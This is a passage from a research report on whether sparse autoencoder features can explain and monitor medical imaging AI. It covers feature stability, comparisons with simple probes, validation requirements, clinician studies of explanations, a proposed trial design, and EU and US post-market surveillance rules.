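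Two autoencoder training runs on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their features, and two on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had names that scored well. Between two of the runs, a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored well in one but had no close match in the other. A convincing name therefore doesn't show that a feature would appear in another run.

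A manufacturer would ship one fixed autoencoder, which gives the same readings for the same X-ray every time, so this does not make a device unreliable from day to day. The problem arises when someone treats the list of features as a complete account of the model. If the list has no feature for text printed at the edge of the image, a second training run might still find one.

Sparse autoencoders are probably most likely to miss rare concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations created from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three designs recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. A manufacturer should therefore not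 cite the absence of a feature as evidence that its model lacks the corresponding shortcut.

More encouragingly, later work suggests that the features that matter most are also the most stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run had a match in about 75% of the others. The features that reappeared almost every time carried most of the information the model needed for its predictions. Removing them did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable features.

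The unstable features also covered roughly the same region of the activation space in every run, but each run divided it up differently. If the same is true of X-ray models, the two dozen drain features that Fel and colleagues found might be a different two dozen in another run, yet still cover the same drains. A reviewer would then learn more from checking whether the whole group is stable than from checking whether feature 216 is.

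Feature stability depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders at each of three settings on a small language model. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. The autoencoder for MAIRA-2 also has about 256 active features, but MAIRA-2's activations contain eight times as many numbers as the small model's, so its features may not be as unstable.

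Lim and colleagues could also predict fairly well from a single run which features were stable, with an AUC of 0.87. A manufacturer could use this as a first check before doing more runs.

Good scores on standard tests do not guarantee that features are stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of text with a reference trained on 500 million activations. With a tenth of the data, reconstruction was almost as good as the reference's, but only 29% of features matched the reference in one common design and 47% in another. With a hundredth of the data, these figures were 2% and 28%. Some paired features had little in common. In one pair, one feature responded to medical topics such as cancer and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

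That is a concern for medical autoencoders, which often have much less data. SAE-Rad, for instance, learned from about 240,000 activations. But chest X-rays are far more alike than texts from the internet, so autoencoders trained on them may need fewer examples.

Researchers have proposed several ways to improve stability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and used them to start a new autoencoder, which reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) tries a penalty on the autoencoder's weights. *Position* (2025) argues that consistency between runs should be a standard criterion for judging autoencoders, and reports a consistency score of about 0.80 out of 1 with suitable design choices.

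The best medical evidence again comes from Zafeiriou and colleagues, who repeated the naming process to get seven versions, three of them built on separately trained autoencoders. The AUC varied by less than 0.01 for five of the six gland shapes, but ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 for comedonecrosis. Expert labels seem to have kept the meaning of most groups stable, even though the individual features probably differed between runs.

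### Do features beat simpler tools?

The main alternative to sparse features is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. An engineer trains it on labelled examples to detect one concept. It needs no autoencoder and takes very little computation.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built on sparse features with ordinary probes in language models. The ordinary probes did better on average, even when labels were scarce or wrong. The sparse-feature probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement.

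Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Sparse features did worse than linear probes, so the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

These comparisons assume that the engineer already knows what to look for. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, argues that the results matter much less to someone who only wants to discover unknown features. The commenter also objects to using the same layer for every task, because a concept may be easier to separate at a different layer, which would put sparse features at a disadvantage. The researchers accept in the post that a future form of sparse autoencoder might be more useful.

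However, Kantamneni and colleagues also tested, to some extent, whether sparse features help discover problems in data. The features at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simple methods achieved similar results. A manufacturer that justifies an autoencoder by its ability to find shortcuts should therefore try a simpler method too.

On medical images, sparse features have held up better. Zafeiriou and colleagues used them to detect one gland shape in biopsies from another hospital and reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for a network trained on the same labels without sparse features. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so neither was clearly better. For grading, the sparse version was slightly less accurate than an otherwise identical network on biopsies similar to its training data, but better at recognising patterns 4 and 5 in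 the other hospital's biopsies.

Simple methods are hard to beat when a shortcut is known and labels for it are available. Fel and colleagues computed a single drain direction from 600 X-rays with drain labels, and it closed most of the gap to balanced training. Their sparse features needed no drain labels. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) used probes at successive stages of a chest X-ray model. In the later stages, the probes gave patients without a pneumothorax a higher score if they had a drain. This exposed the shortcut without an autoencoder, but only because the researchers could separate patients with drains from those without.

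Some alternatives need neither an autoencoder nor a new set of features. In *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*, the best number in a CT model's activation identified a finding with an average AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the best ten. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a similar case for components that language models already contain.

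### Tests that random features can pass

A high interpretability score is good evidence only if meaningless features would score much lower. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. The models had learned nothing, but automatic naming still produced plausible descriptions of the features, and these scored about as well as descriptions for trained models. A feature can respond to a pattern in the text even if the model does nothing useful with that pattern.

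Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. In one version, they kept each feature's direction close to its random starting point. This version almost matched normal autoencoders on naming (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72). It did as well at editing facts (0.73 against 0.72), a test that might involve changing the model's answer about which country Paris is in without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

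These results are slightly less damning than they sound, because a direction that stays "close" could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders.

Medical images may be an easier case, because trained and random networks differed clearly in Wesp and colleagues' anatomy test. A reviewer could reasonably ask for the same comparison with any device, because it takes little effort and rules out an obvious alternative explanation.

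### The validation a feature would need

In 2017, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the FDA and the EU, published a three-part framework for the clinical evaluation of medical software. Valid clinical association means that the software's output has an established link to the patient's condition. Analytical validation means that the software processes its input correctly and reliably. Clinical validation means that the output achieves its purpose in the intended patients and setting.

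The framework does not mention features, but a feature on a radiologist's screen is an output, so the same three parts can reasonably apply.

| Part of the framework | What the manufacturer would need to show for "chest drain" |
|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | A visible drain has a known clinical meaning, in this case that someone has already treated the patient |
| Analytical validation: expert labels | Sensitivity and specificity against radiologists' labels, including on X-rays where the feature is weak |
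| Analytical validation: causal test | Removing the feature changes the score by about the amount displayed, and by more than removing random features does |
| Analytical validation: stability | Retrained autoencoders find features that detect the same drains |
| Clinical validation | The feature works across hospitals, scanners and patient groups, and helps the people who use it |

Clinical association is the easiest part to establish for a feature like "chest drain", since doctors already know what a drain means. It would be much harder to establish for a feature that predicts disease but matches no finding described in textbooks.

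To test the feature against expert labels and measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, a manufacturer needs roughly 250 X-rays with drains. If 5% of patients have a drain, it must collect about 5,000 X-rays, and as many again for each hospital or patient group that it reports separately. It could save effort by seeking out X-rays with drains, but would then have to recalculate how often the feature is right at the lower rate of drains among its usual patients.

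Hospitals and scanners need separate tests because even good models react to them. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an evaluation of 20 pathology models in 34 medical centres, which found that the models were persistently sensitive to non-biological differences. In another study, scanning the same slides on different devices shifted the models' probabilities even when their AUC hardly changed. Similarly, a feature could still rank X-rays correctly even if the strength that signals a drain differed between scanners.

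Zafeiriou and colleagues also tested their system on a public collection of biopsies, each scanned on three scanners. On two of the scanners, the named features accounted for 38% of the total feature strength in tumour tissue. On the third, they accounted for 31%, and the system's grades agreed less well with the pathologists'. A manufacturer with this result would have to fix the problem, exclude that scanner or warn its users.

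Their study covered much of the table, with expert labels, matched random removals, repeated training and data from elsewhere, but it did not test whether the features help pathologists. It also needed pathologists' outlines for more than 800 tissue samples to name 69 features. No manufacturer could realistically do this for all 12,288 features in an autoencoder like the one Fel and colleagues used. A manufacturer could instead validate the few groups of features that matter most to its claims, such as drains and the edge of the lung, and show the rest of the score as a single unvalidated amount. It would have to repeat the tests after retraining the model.

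## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An accurate feature panel is worth showing to radiologists only if it helps them make better decisions. Nobody seems to have tested this for sparse features, but researchers have run dozens of experiments with heat maps, marked-up images and lists of influential inputs. Clinicians who see these explanations usually trust the AI more, but their accuracy improves less often. The explanations have rarely helped them catch the AI's mistakes.

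### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Different experiments on explanations measure how much clinicians trust the AI, how confident they are in their own diagnosis, how often they agree with the AI, how often they are right, or how long they take. Accuracy matters most to patients. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as people's average accuracy with it minus their average accuracy without it.

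Even this measure depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the imaginary pneumothorax detector answers yes or no, so that a radiologist who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one. If p is the share of X-rays the detector gets right, a the share of its right answers that radiologists accept, and b the share of its wrong answers that they accept, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

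The table compares two invented panels. The persuasive one makes radiologists accept more of the detector's answers, right or wrong, while the informative one helps them tell which answers are right.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy if the detector is right 90% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 80% | 60% | 76% | 64% |
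| Persuasive panel | 90% | 70% | 84% | 66% |
| Informative panel | 85% | 40% | 82.5% | 75% |

In a trial where the detector is right 90% of the time, the persuasive panel performs better than the informative one, even though it makes radiologists accept more of the detector's mistakes. In untreated patients, the detector finds only 60% of collapsed lungs, and at that rate the informative panel performs far better. If the AI in an experiment is always right, the most persuasive display will always perform best.

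Researchers call the danger of persuasive explanations for wrong advice the "white box paradox", according to *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*

### A biased model and its heat maps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) came close to testing whether an explanation can expose a shortcut. The study recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant was assigned three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw explanations marked on the X-rays.

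Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with each model.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so a moderate benefit is possible. Even a 7.2-point benefit would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than with no AI.

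The problem was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This is discouraging, but a feature panel might do better because it could name bone density directly. The participants were also not radiologists, who might have found the highlights stranger.

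A separate experiment in 2022 compared two kinds of explanation. The researchers showed eight chest X-rays to 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, and gave each physician correct advice on six and wrong advice on two. Some physicians saw boxes drawn around the important areas, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. Radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation by hand to imitate a good AI system.

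When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical X-rays. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with typical X-rays, a difference that could easily be chance. Physicians also accepted advice faster with boxes, whether or not it was correct. Their usefulness ratings for the two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly, so they may not have noticed the boxes' influence.

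Two of the eight X-rays showed a pneumothorax. Physicians identified it 95% of the time when the advice was correct, but only 23% of the time when the advice was pneumonia. Every group received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they made these mistakes more or less common. It does show how strongly wrong advice can mislead physicians about pneumothorax, the condition the imaginary detector looks for.

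### Experiments in which the AI was always right

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 222 physicians correct advice on chest X-rays, with or without a mark showing where the abnormality was. The marks improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7%, making them as accurate as the radiologists. The radiologists' improvement of 3.4% was not statistically significant, though the marks seemed to help them considerably on one difficult X-ray.

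This is useful evidence that an explanation can help a less specialised doctor find something that is really there. But the experiment included no wrong advice, so it can't show whether the same doctors would have accepted it if it came with a clear explanation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges the same limitation in its own study.

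The most encouraging result for radiologists comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, an experiment published in 2024 in which they examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions with help from either a black-box AI or one that explained its answers. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.1% with the black box and 83.8% with explanations. Both groups detected disease at the same rate (90.4%), so the improvement apparently came from fewer false alarms. A feature panel might help in the same way, because a radiologist who saw that a drain had triggered an alert could dismiss the alert.

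### Prescribing in intensive care

Lists of important inputs look more like a feature panel than heat maps do. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested such a list with 86 intensive care doctors, who chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Depending on the patient, the doctors had no help or saw other doctors' doses, an AI's suggestion, or an AI's suggestion with a list of the patient variables that most influenced it.

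The AI's suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with 85 ml when the list was added. The shift in the other drug was the same with and without the list. The list therefore had no detectable extra influence, and doctors took about as long in every condition. The experiment can't show whether their decisions improved, because nobody knows the correct dose for these patients.

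Some of the doctors said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. Sparse features could have the same problem, because a faithful panel will sometimes list things that make no medical sense, and a doctor can't easily tell whether the model has found a new sign of disease or a shortcut.

The advice itself can strongly influence clinicians' decisions. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which simulated a ward with a physical mock-up, physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a dermatology study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners rejected wrong advice from an AI.

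Explanations can help physicians reject unsafe advice only if physicians look at the explanations carefully. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* measured physicians' attention to explanations in simulated intensive care, with both safe and unsafe recommendations. The physicians gave the explanations no more attention when the advice was unsafe.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

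The experiment closest to a test of named features is reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024). Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built an AI that looks for established signs of melanoma, such as grey patterns and thick branched lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The display names the signs and outlines where they appear.

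In one study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and adding the explanation made little further difference.

| Outcome | AI diagnosis only | AI diagnosis and explanation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
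| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | No |
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% | Yes |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | No |

With the explanation, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses increased by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%. Both changes were clearly significant, but the diagnoses were hardly more accurate. The increase in agreement with wrong diagnoses could be chance, but a safety measure should reduce such agreement.

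Experts often gave different reasons for a diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap between the signs that two clinicians chose for the same image, where 0 means none in common and 1 means all. The average was 0.28, almost the same as the 0.27 between the clinicians and the AI. A panel that uses medical vocabulary is therefore not guaranteed to match a particular doctor's reasoning.

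A 2025 follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had a better result. Balanced accuracy among 76 dermatologists rose significantly, from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation added. But each dermatologist diagnosed only 16 images, always first without explanations and then again with them, so the second look could account for some of the improvement. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The dermatologists' eyes also stopped at more points on the screen when they had explanations, which suggests extra mental effort.

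### What the recent reviews found

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The studies differed too much for a meta-analysis, and about two-thirds had ten clinicians or fewer. The reviewers considered only eight studies to have a low risk of bias.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
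|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI errs | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for decisions overstate the benefit of explanations, because some of the studies compared AI plus explanations with no AI at all. For example, the review counts as positive an experiment in which the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. The AI's prediction alone had already raised it to 87.7%, and the further gain from heat maps was not significant. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed after seeing the explanations, 31% changed for the worse.

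Only six results concern safety, and they are the most relevant to a detector that relies on a shortcut. In one of the negative studies, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even when the researchers had deliberately chosen cases it got wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians became less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer as the explanations became more detailed. Outside their main analysis, Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. Heat maps with numerical attributes are fairly similar to a feature panel that shows contributions.

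Few studies have been done in working hospitals, and their results conflict. Heat maps did not change the diagnoses of 45 emergency physicians who used them on COVID-19 X-rays during routine work, while a study at three other centres reported significantly better diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support the assumption that any explanation makes AI safer. This weakens the case for using a feature panel to meet the human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the AI Act.

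Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, published in February 2026, covers 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 evaluations. Explanations generally increased trust and confidence, but they often also increased mental effort and did not match how clinicians reason.

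Explanations have helped in some cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review from June 2026, describes a study that varied whether the AI's recommendations were correct. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. An explanation panel can therefore be informative, but developers can't assume that theirs will be.

The type of explanation probably matters. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, the two studies with positive safety results both used displays designed to make clinicians compare alternatives. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. The studies had only 10 and 16 participants, so the results need repeating. A feature panel could similarly list the strongest contributions for and against pneumothorax side by side.

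Explanations based on medical concepts also look promising, though the review found only six studies of them. In one study, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with concept-based explanations, while two studies of heat maps for prostate scans had poor results. But in another study, scores for individual concepts raised six clinicians' confidence in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

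### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians often say they want something very like a feature panel. According to Chanda and colleagues, a 2019 survey by Tonekaboni and colleagues found that clinicians want to know which characteristics determine a model's output. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* describes a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, in which those who found the AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it.

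More recent interviews also support making explanations resemble medical reasoning. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of software for judging how far a cancer has spread, found that the format closest to clinical reasoning earned the most trust but also took the most mental effort. An abstract format often undermined trust, and a list of several dozen features, each with a small contribution, would probably do the same.

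Two studies in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a 2025 review, found that explanations matter most when the AI disagrees with the doctor. This makes sense, because advice that only confirms a decision can't improve it. But some doctors seem to value agreement for its own sake. One physician in the review was comfortable with a psychiatric tool partly because its recommendations "never surprised" them.

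Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's output. A manufacturer could therefore get excellent ratings for a feature panel that doesn't affect clinicians' decisions, or that makes mistakes more convincing.

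### What carries over to sparse features

Specialists have reviewed sparse features to check their names, but no published study appears to have given clinicians such features and measured their decisions. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) uses features to explain why a medical search system ranks one document above another. For a question about laboratory tests for newborns taking retinoids, a type of drug, a highly relevant passage ranked only 23rd because three features favoured a passage that mentioned those features' topics more explicitly. An "infant health" feature favoured the better passage but did not outweigh the other three. An engineer could learn a lot from this, but the study involved no human subjects.

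Findings about how people respond to advice probably apply to feature-level explanations too. Clinicians accepted wrong advice with several kinds of explanation, including some that radiologists had prepared by hand, so a more faithful method would not necessarily stop them from accepting it. It is also safe to assume that trust ratings will be as unreliable for feature panels as for other displays.

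The finding that heat maps failed to expose a biased model applies less well to feature-level explanations, because a feature can identify the cue the model used. Chanda and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle whether identifying the cue helps. Their AI's explanations could include only genuine signs of melanoma or of harmless moles, so they could never have shown that it was relying on a ruler in the photo. The experiment tested whether good reasons help clinicians, but the main argument for sparse features is that clinicians would notice when a model relies on bad ones.

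None of the experiments shows how radiologists would respond to a wrongly named feature, a large unexplained remainder, or two dozen features that all mean "drain".

### The trial that would settle it

A trial could use archived chest X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and a real detector that relies partly on drains. Researchers would randomly assign radiologists to five groups.

| Group | What the radiologists see | What the group is for |
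|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The X-ray | Accuracy without AI |
| Score | The X-ray and the detector's score | Effect of the AI alone |
| Feature panel | The score, the main features and the unexplained remainder | Effect of the explanation |
| Sham panel | The score and a panel from another X-ray with a similar score | Whether the panel's content matters or just its presence |
| Warning | The score and a sentence about the detector's weakness in patients without drains | Whether ordinary disclosure works as well |

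The main outcome should be how often radiologists correct the detector's errors when they see the feature panel, compared with when they see only the score. The researchers should also set a limit in advance on how much accuracy may fall when the detector is right, because a panel that made radiologists reject every output would do well on the main outcome. They should record confidence and trust, but not count an increase in either as a success. They should also measure reading time, partly because the FDA doubts that clinicians can review the basis for urgent recommendations.

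The detector should be wrong on about 30% of the X-rays. That is probably more than in practice, but a realistic share would require many more radiologists. Suppose radiologists accept 60% of wrong answers when they see only the score, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. They would need about 385 decisions on wrong answers in each group if all the decisions were independent. Decisions by the same radiologist are not independent, so they would need more. If each radiologist reads 60 X-rays and the correlation between one radiologist's decisions is 0.1, the trial needs about 58 radiologists per group when 30% of the detector's answers are wrong, and about 96 when 10% are.

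The researchers should not tell radiologists the error rate, and should report results separately for cases the detector gets right and cases it gets wrong. A hospital could then put its own detector's accuracy into the formula above. The result should still be treated with caution, because radiologists who see many mistakes in the study may become more suspicious of the detector than they would be at work.

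The wrong answers should include both false alarms and missed cases, because a panel may help with only one of them. If a drain triggers an alert for a lung that has already recovered, the panel lists the drain and the radiologist can discount the alert. If the detector misses a collapsed lung in an untreated patient, there is no drain to list, and the radiologist sees a low score and a few weak features, which might be reassuring. Missed cases are usually more dangerous, and the plain warning might work better for them.

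The unaided group would also allow a comparison with a much simpler approach, combining independent human and AI judgments. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses data from four earlier experiments with explanations, including Chanda and colleagues'. Combining judgments was more accurate than giving people explained AI advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. For the dermatologists, it increased accuracy by three percentage points. The researchers could combine the unaided radiologists' answers with the detector's in a similar way, without recruiting anyone else.

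Asking radiologists to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's could also help. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, an October 2026 article, cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But it should be a separate experiment, because if every group did it, too little over-reliance might remain for the panel to reduce.

If the panel did well, the next step would be a trial in working hospitals, where radiologists are busier and their decisions affect real patients. Its main outcome could be how quickly patients with a collapsed lung get treatment. Ud Din and colleagues found that studies of explanations have almost never examined whether patients benefit.

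## Whether feature monitoring could meet post-market surveillance duties

Only the manufacturer needs to see the results of feature monitoring, so it does not depend on how radiologists react to a panel. No EU or US rule requires it, but it could supply some of the evidence manufacturers must collect after a product goes on sale, mainly by showing them where to look for a problem. The strictest duties, however, concern harmed patients and wrong diagnoses, which a manufacturer can't learn about from activations alone.

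### EU surveillance duties

Manufacturers must already comply with Articles 83 to 88 of the MDR. Article 83 requires them to actively collect data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risk. Article 84 requires a surveillance plan that includes indicators and threshold values for reassessing the device's benefits and risks. The activation rate of a "chest drain" feature could be one of these indicators, if the manufacturer can explain why a change in that rate matters for safety.

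The plan must also cover clinical follow-up (collecting data on how the device performs in real patients) or justify leaving it out. A count of X-rays that activate a drain feature doesn't show how the device performs until someone compares the count with correct and missed diagnoses.

Article 85 requires a surveillance report for class I devices, and Article 86 requires a more detailed one for the higher classes. Manufacturers must update the more detailed report at least once a year for classes IIb and III and at least every two years for class IIa. It must include conclusions about benefits and risks, so feature counts could only be supporting material.

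Under Article 87, manufacturers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. A decline in a device's performance can count as an incident. If the pneumothorax detector began missing more collapsed lungs, that would probably be a serious incident, because a missed case might lead to death. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway.

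Feature monitoring could make the period for reporting an incident start earlier. An alarm about one feature probably isn't an incident, but a manufacturer that ignored the alarm and later found that its device had missed cases would have trouble arguing that it had no warning.

Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents or expected side effects if the rise could substantially affect the balance of benefits and risks. Feature monitoring uses similar statistics, but Article 88 requires manufacturers to count incidents rather than features.

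The AI Act would add three duties from August 2028, if legislators keep medical devices in its high-risk regime. One of these, in Article 12, requires systems to record events automatically, including events that help to identify risks and to monitor the product after sale. Feature strengths would suit such a log and take up little space, since one activation with 256 active features at eight bytes each needs about two kilobytes. But a provider can probably comply without them by logging the model version, the input and the score.

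Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to have a monitoring plan and systematically collect performance data, so that they can check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Device manufacturers can build this monitoring into their MDR surveillance. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, but for medical devices it applies only to breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination, because the MDR already covers injuries.

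### US surveillance duties

In the United States, the main binding duty is to report adverse events. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the rules. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. They usually have 30 days, but only five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The regulation names trend analysis as one way a manufacturer might learn that it needs to act. The FDA's quality regulation also requires manufacturers to handle complaints and gather feedback on products in use.

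The FDA has recommended more than this, but its recommendations are not binding. In its January 2025 draft guidance, it advised that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. The FDA also warns in the draft that a confounder present in both the development and validation data may be particularly hard to identify. That is a good reason to keep looking for shortcuts after sale, when the device is used on patients from other hospitals.

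A manufacturer can choose to submit a predetermined change control plan to get approval for future changes in advance. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a final version in August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). A manufacturer could name a change in the drain features as the trigger for retraining, but would still have to test the retrained model's accuracy before releasing it.

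The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) has no legal force but gives some idea of what the agency might want. The agency asked how manufacturers and others measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which data sources they rely on and what triggers a closer look. It mentioned detecting changes in inputs and outputs, but not in a model's internal activity. It was particularly interested in methods already used at scale in clinics, and feature monitoring does not appear to be one of them.

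The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026, open for comment until October) describes three ways to monitor a device after sale, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The manufacturer could repeat the tests done before approval, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, or watch for drift, meaning a change in patients, equipment or practice where the model is used.

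In the same paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, has lobbied for this trade since 2024 and argues that it would save manufacturers money while giving the FDA more evidence. That may be true if the monitoring includes confirmed diagnoses. If it consisted mainly of internal signals, the FDA would be replacing direct evidence of accuracy with much weaker evidence.

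| Duty or document | Legal force | What feature monitoring could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| MDR surveillance system, plan and reports (Articles 83–86) | Binding | An indicator with a threshold, alongside clinical data |
| MDR incidents and trends (Articles 87–88) | Binding | Clues for an investigation, but no substitute for incidents |
| AI Act logs (Article 12) | Binding from August 2028 | Extra entries in the log |
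| AI Act monitoring plan (Article 72) | Binding from August 2028 | One source of data, alongside performance |
| AI Act incidents (Article 73) | Binding from August 2028 | Possible clues to discrimination |
| US adverse event reports | Binding | Clues for an investigation |
| FDA draft guidance (January 2025) | Draft, not binding | Part of a monitoring plan |
| US change control plan | Optional, but binding on changes made under it | A trigger for retraining |
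| FDA request for comment (2025) and discussion paper (2026) | None | A method to suggest to the FDA |

### Gaps in adverse event reports

Adverse event reports work poorly for AI, which strengthens the case for any kind of monitoring. Babic, Cohen and colleagues searched the FDA's database and linked 943 reports to 823 AI devices for 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). Only two reports came under QAS, one of the FDA's product codes for software that flags urgent scans.

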